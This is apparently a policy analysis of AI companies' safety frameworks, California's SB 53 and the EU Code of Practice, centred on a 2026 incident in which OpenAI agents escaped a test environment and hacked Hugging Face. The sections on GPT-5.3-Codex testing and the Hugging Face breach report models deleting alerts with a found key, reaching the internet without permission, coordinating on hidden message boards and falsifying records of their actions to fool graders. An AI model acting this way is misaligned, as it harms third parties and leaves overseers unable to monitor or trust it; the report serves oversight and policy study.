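Even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company could skip the safeguards only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement.

OpenAI had been more cautious about hacking. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in that category either, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argues that OpenAI should have applied the same rule to autonomy, and would then have owed the safeguards on either reading. This criticism is convincing, but it is weaker as a legal argument because the framework leaves decisions about thresholds to OpenAI's "holistic judgment".

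The test results were mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. It succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor. In one of them, it found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts it had set off, a loophole OpenAI later closed. OpenAI had asked it to attack the network, so this doesn't suggest bad intent, but evading monitoring is the ability the safeguards are meant to protect against. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions. OpenAI may well have been right that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it could not demonstrate this.

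OpenAI had some protection in place, having monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months. It took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. On a plain reading of the framework, this concession is close to admitting a breach.

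California's attorney general has not publicly taken a side. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. In mid-August it still described changes to the framework as future work, but by then it had changed which document it offers as its framework under the law.

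### Two sets of promises

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now declares as its framework under SB 53 and also uses for the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", according to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

The new document repeats the older one's highest cyber threshold, called Critical, almost word for word. But it omits both the disputed line about misalignment safeguards and a pledge to halt development when a model reaches that threshold. In their place, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to bring risks to "acceptable levels". The Midas Project could hardly have made its February allegation under this wording, because it doesn't require any specific safeguard.

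Anthropic had separated its voluntary safety policy from its legal compliance document five months earlier. When it endorsed SB 53, it listed among the law's requirements that companies be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an existing practice that the law would formalise. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that it is so easy to comply with that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had done so.

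Both companies wrote their separate new documents to meet legal requirements. There are innocent reasons for keeping them separate, since the legal definitions of risk differ from the companies' own, and OpenAI's new framework covers harmful manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework leaves out. But these reasons do not explain why the legal document is vaguer. OpenAI copied the Critical threshold into it and could have copied the safeguards too.

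SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks easily. OpenAI could apparently have deleted the disputed line the day before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and explained the change afterwards. The law's fines are too small to make a company delay an important model, but even a small fine and an embarrassing lawsuit may be enough to encourage vague wording, since companies lose almost nothing by using it.

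Enforcement could also discourage honesty. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, notes that critics were punishing the company for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. The Midas Project would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had rated the model below High or said nothing about the limits of its monitoring. Understated risk ratings might do more damage than vague promises, because they are harder for readers to detect.

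Even without a law, companies have a reason to avoid precise promises, because outsiders can check them more easily. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding. Google's looser promise required new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so outsiders could not easily prove that Google had broken it. In February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google at first told The Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the upgrade, then that it had carried out additional ones.

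### Why the pledges to pause weakened

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. SB 53 probably explains only a small part of these changes.

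Anthropic's case is the best documented. On 24 February 2026 it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic had already told California that its legal framework was a different document, so weakening the policy brought it little legal benefit under SB 53.

Anthropic gave other reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Politicians had also turned against regulation, which made it less likely that governments would impose the same safeguards on everyone. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic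 cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds another justification for the change: the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Legal enforcement creates much the same incentive, but it adds only slightly to the existing pressure because a pause would cost Anthropic far more than a $1 million fine.

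Anthropic did add commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to grade its own progress towards public safety goals. These give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but less assurance about what Anthropic will do with it. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is. By July it had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

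OpenAI had loosened its commitments before SB 53 contained any reporting duties. Its April 2025 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Competition, not the law, explains this clause. The law is a much better explanation for the missing pledge to halt in OpenAI's May 2026 document. Google DeepMind and Meta faced both competition and the new laws, so the institute's finding alone does not show which mattered more to them.

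### The Astra pause

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a demanding promise that it had left out of its legal framework. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

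Eleven days later, OpenAI described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

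SB 53 does not easily explain the pause, since OpenAI's legal framework no longer contained the pledge to halt. The voluntary framework probably influenced the company, which cited it when announcing the pause. But OpenAI also had a more urgent reason to act, because in July other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI named that incident as one of two developments behind the slowdown.

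The July incident had also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought these models had probably already reached Critical. Johnston agreed but acknowledged that the threshold's reference to exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, and later said it had assessed one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI would have found it hard to carry on as normal with another Critical model when critics were already accusing it of ignoring one.

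It is also debatable whether OpenAI fully kept its promise. The Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced its stricter controls the day after deciding it could not rule out Critical capability, and some training and testing of Astra continued under them. This may satisfy the wording, but OpenAI decides what counts as a Critical standard. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, but it was still promising an update after the pause began.

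Later in August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and warned that the new costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. The request suggests that OpenAI objects mainly to bearing costs that its rivals avoid, rather than only wanting to promise less. The same concern was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge.

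Minimum standards for every framework would address that objection and make it harder for a company to comply by publishing a vague document. Gallagher suggests following financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it. She also reports Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength in such a fast-moving field. An expert body could revise its standards faster than a legislature could amend a law, which answers part of Ball's objection. But it would need people who understand frontier models well, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate.

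## An incident no state law clearly required anyone to report: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public within days of finding out. California officials later concluded that the law had not required OpenAI to tell the state.

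### Two announcements

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company wrote that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face was still checking whether the breach affected customers or partners and did not know whose AI model was responsible.

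Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the breach. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then the FBI already knew about the attack, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

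OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but staying silent would have been risky. Hugging Face had gone public about the breach and was investigating, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would report an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

### Applying the legal definition

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an event counts only if it is one of these:

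- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

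The breach caused no reported injuries, so the clauses on weights and loss of control, which require physical harm, do not apply. It also fell far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the words, since they spent days attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge. But SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, a condition that *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* traces to late amendments to the bill. Without that condition, the breach would probably have been reportable.

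The remaining clause, on deception, applies only if several conditions all hold. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it uncertain whether each one was met. The models had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might count as deceiving the company. But they might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and outsiders did not yet know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

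The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which fits the text better. The exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

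Arnold and Llerena thought that increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, because the breach did limited financial damage and was far smaller than the disasters the law describes. This seems slightly too strict, since the clause requires evidence that the risk has grown, not a near-catastrophe. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so it would have some difficulty arguing that the incident showed no material increase in risk.

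### The state's conclusion

California's officials were more certain. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had been asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, and he did not directly answer.

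Snow also did not explain which condition the breach had not met. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described the threshold to him in terms of deaths, injuries and billion-dollar damage. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents in much the same way. Neither description includes the deception clause, the only condition that could have applied. The office may have considered that clause privately, but Snow gave no sign that it had.

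He also spoke sixteen days before important evidence on deception came out. OpenAI had let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist study the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the AI agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, all of which seemed to be small trials.

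In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents tried to fool the program they expected to grade their test, not OpenAI's staff. A lawyer could argue that a grading program is not part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". But a falsified record would also mislead any employee or monitoring system that relied on it, so the case for calling this deception is much stronger than in July.

The state has not publicly changed its position. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident was not reportable.

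Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that SB 53's deception clause makes the duty to report depend on what an investigation finds. A developer often needs to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or whether the danger has grown. For example, at the August hearing OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said he could not give a definite legal classification of the incident because the investigation wasn't finished. The hearing took place 22 days after the alert, and SB 53 allows 15 days for a report.

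New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a similar breach would raise the same doubts there once those states' laws take effect in 2027.

Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach, the state would have learned little. A report under SB 53 has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's report would have been due in early August and exempt from public records requests. The company published a longer account two days after the alert. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

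OpenAI later explained that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so SB 53 would never have required a transparency report on it either. The confidential summaries of internal use could have covered the prototype, but the public would not have seen them.

### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI's first account named the victim and one of the models, explained the purpose of the test and described in general terms what the models had done. Arnold and Llerena listed what the account left out, including how hard the test environment had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, and when it planned to resume testing.

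On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the models had also entered four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more during other evaluations. It had taken the research prototype out of use. On 29 July it announced that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings, and that METR and Redwood would study the models' behaviour.

The most damaging facts came out in August. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI staff revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards to communicate with each other during training since May. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, 37 pages long according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the findings that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July heavy agent activity caused an outage, after which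 the security team made repairs and the tests resumed.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage had not known about the message board or understood its significance, and it was still reviewing why. It may not have established all this by 21 July, when it called its findings preliminary. But a reader of the July account could have thought that the breach came without warning, when one part of the company had seen signs of trouble six weeks before the attack.

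### What the outside reviewers could examine

The review by Wijk and colleagues came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the reviewers saw came from 7 July or later. The investigation period excluded the warning signs in May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

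Within those dates, the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The answer was somewhat favourable to the models, since many tasks were impossible, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat.

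The reviewers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job, but that their report contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. The public still has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew and when.

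METR's staff had unusually good evidence about the agents in this breach but could not judge how they were monitored. This is a serious gap, because the breach was partly a failure of supervision. METR's Frontier Risk Report had examined both what companies' agents can do and how the companies monitor them.

The other terms were similar to those of METR's earlier work. The reviewers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the noted redactions concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype that drove most of the attack.

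They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, because these were far too long for three people to read. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. They did not notice it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In OpenAI's favour, it gave the reviewers more access as the review went on. It had planned to host them for two days but invited them back twice, and the number of transcripts they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The reviewers used the additional data to substantially revise their report.

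OpenAI had written in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions, but the reviewers concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was graded so that they could trick the grader. The reviewers estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The review is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, and nobody could have produced it from public documents or from the short report that SB 53 requires.

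### Other companies look at their records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 logs. It found three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. In each, a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, and Guru described the mistake as a miscommunication with the outside company running the test.

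Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53's duty to report covers only frontier models, so Anthropic would not have had to report that case even if somebody had been hurt.

Meta disclosed a similar incident soon after KQED pointed out in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers did not mean that nothing had happened there. Snow told the hearing that the state knew of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary public disclosure.

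In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident either. OpenAI's July updates had mentioned other accounts and services that its models had used, but not a hijacked website. Either OpenAI knew about the incident and chose to leave it out, or its review missed it. This is a better test of voluntary reporting than the Hugging Face breach, because there was less outside pressure to disclose it and the public learned about it from journalists.

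### Investigations by state attorneys general

State attorneys general turned to other laws. On 3 August Iowa's attorney general announced that a coalition of 15 states was demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI told the outlet that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities.

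California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, notes that Bonta already has a binding agreement with OpenAI, which accepted security commitments in 2025 when he cleared its corporate restructuring. That agreement may be more useful to him than SB 53's incident rules, but it doesn't cover other developers.

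These investigations could uncover what the outside reviewers were not allowed to examine, since a subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents. They also show a drawback of relying on voluntary disclosure. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI deserved scrutiny for hacking another company, but a rival that found a similar incident in its own logs might decide it was safer to say nothing. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would make silence less tempting.

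### Proposals to widen reporting

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. METR had already proposed that companies systematically log cases where agents clearly defy their developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth (The Decoder).

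Arnold and Llerena make the most detailed proposal. They would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as events that reveal unexpected or dangerous capabilities, or failures of safety and security. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and a full report later. Regulators could refine the rules as the technology changes and investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

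The Frontier Model Forum argues that under broad definitions, minor reports would obscure serious ones. This objection has some merit for a category as wide as "failures of safety and security", but little for cases where a model breaks into another organisation's systems. Companies have disclosed only a handful of these, so officials could easily read a report on each.

OpenAI proposed a similar definition on 21 August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reports that developers would have to monitor their models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide whether the models were deceptive. But the state would learn the results of the monitoring only if companies also had to report them. The definition would also miss a model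 that took over only its own developer's computers.

Some people were suspicious of OpenAI's motives. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist's cynical interpretation that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Others suspected that the new costs would hold back smaller rivals. OpenAI had made this point itself a year earlier, while lobbying for fewer state requirements, in a letter to Governor Newsom quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

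The harm to smaller rivals would depend on which companies the new rules covered. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, and lawmakers could exempt them from monitoring too. Reporting incidents would cost much less than continuous monitoring, so there is less reason to exempt small companies from a reporting duty. Calvin, who has criticised OpenAI's record on SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

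Anthropic raised a different change at the August hearing. Guru asked whether California should lower the computing-power threshold for frontier models, since less capable models had also done dangerous things. This could extend the law to more small companies than OpenAI's proposal would, but it would also close the gap that left out one of Anthropic's incidents.

As of 5 December 2026, California does not appear to have changed its definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. In November, Singer and colleagues were still calling for fuller incident reporting. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

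A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the yearly review of the law's definitions does not cover what counts as an incident. Snow told the August hearing that his office was evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

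## Confidential reports to a regulator: the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September 2026. The office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Under the Act and its accompanying Code of Practice, developers send the office much more than they must send California, including unredacted results of their safety tests, but the public sees very little of this material.

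### A binding law and a voluntary code

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

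The Act describes these duties only briefly. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) but does not set a number of days. The Code supplies such details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text, July 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security.

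A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act and knows in advance what the AI Office will look for. The Commission must also take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. But signing gives no immunity, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Not signing therefore gives a company some freedom over how it complies, but makes it less certain that the Commission will be satisfied.

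Most of the large Western developers signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made the same commitments as the others on severe risks but none on copyright. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

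### From the framework to the Model Report

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of danger, describes the safeguards it would need at each level, and estimates when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. It sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

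The company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges that the risks meet them. Under the Code, it need only give a "high-level description" of the safeguards at each level. This may help explain why OpenAI promises little more than "appropriate" measures in the framework it uses for both California and the EU.

The Model Report, which covers a particular model, is much more demanding. The company must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release.

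The Model Report would fill most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in 2025 system cards. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that it can't pick the flattering ones. It must explain how the testers got the model's best performance and how the scores compare with human scores. It must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would fail.

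Signatories must also include information that matters beyond a single model. One example in the Code is a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. The provision seems meant for findings like Google's discovery that a misplaced penalty taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

A company can skip outside evaluation, regular updates and publication for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The exemption therefore mostly helps companies that release smaller or cheaper models, because a new flagship would rarely qualify.

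A more important gap is that companies don't have to submit a Model Report for models they never put on the market. OpenAI's research prototype, which did most of the hacking in July, would not have needed one. The AI Office might have learned about it indirectly, since a Model Report on a released model must describe in general terms how the company's more advanced models may differ. California's confidential summaries of internal use address these models more directly, though they may be short.

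### Six-monthly updates and "redundant documentation"

Industry objected to regular reporting while the Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued the model providers' case. It criticised a proposal that companies report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them, on the grounds that this would divert safety engineers and researchers "towards producing redundant documentation". It proposed that companies report updates only when a major shift in a model's risks made them necessary.

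The final text gave industry part of what it wanted. A signatory now assesses its framework every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it. The assessment must list every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. But the Code doesn't require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, which automatically receives only the framework and any updates. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a regulator would have found a list of the company's lapses more useful than a revised framework.

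The six-month interval remains for Model Reports, but only for a company's most capable models on the market. The company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Events such as a near miss or evidence that the original tests were inaccurate also trigger updates. If the company deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must finish the updated report before customers get the new version.

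These exceptions remove most of the objection. The Code doesn't require a second report on an unchanged model, which would be redundant. Anthropic has since promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, which suggests that a large developer can manage the burden. The leading companies also release new flagship models so often that the six-month deadline will probably rarely matter to them.

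### Outside evaluators

The same lobbying paper objected to giving outside evaluators broad access to models and called for the Code to recognise alternatives such as bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). The final text lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release, but it requires outside evaluation before release. A company can skip this evaluation only if the model is similarly safe or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator.

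Evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and testers should, where appropriate, get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company must attach any available outside reports to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning if available. Except in unusual cases, the company can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is a stronger right to publish than METR had in some of its reviews for Anthropic, where Anthropic could veto publication. But it applies to models on the market, whereas METR's most revealing work concerned what companies were doing internally.

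### Deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within a fixed number of days after learning that their model was involved. They must report even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
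| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause and include any connected pattern of near misses. California's law requires only a short description, so the EU would learn much more about the same event.

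The Code's weak point is the definition of a serious incident. According to a guide by Agent Liability EU, the Code has no definition of its own and relies on the Act's, which covers death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. Cyberattacks are not on that list, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them.

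The Hugging Face breach fits the Code's deadlines much better than it fits the Act's definition. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack, which the Code names as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

Under the Act's definition, somebody would also have to show serious damage. The agents injured nobody and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. This access might count as serious harm to property, or as a violation of data protection rights if the datasets contained personal information, but neither is obvious. If the two texts conflict, the Act's definition prevails.

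Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Even so, the EU's test is more practical for a case like this than the one in California's SB 53, because a company can usually establish what its model did to a victim sooner than whether the model meant to deceive its developer. Arnold and Llerena found that establishing this intent was part of the difficulty with SB 53.

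Two earlier incidents were harder to classify. In May, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report.

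*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this as a report the Act required. That may be too strong, since the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incidents" rather narrowly, since it reported the worst of its known incidents but not this one. Two days before that article, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

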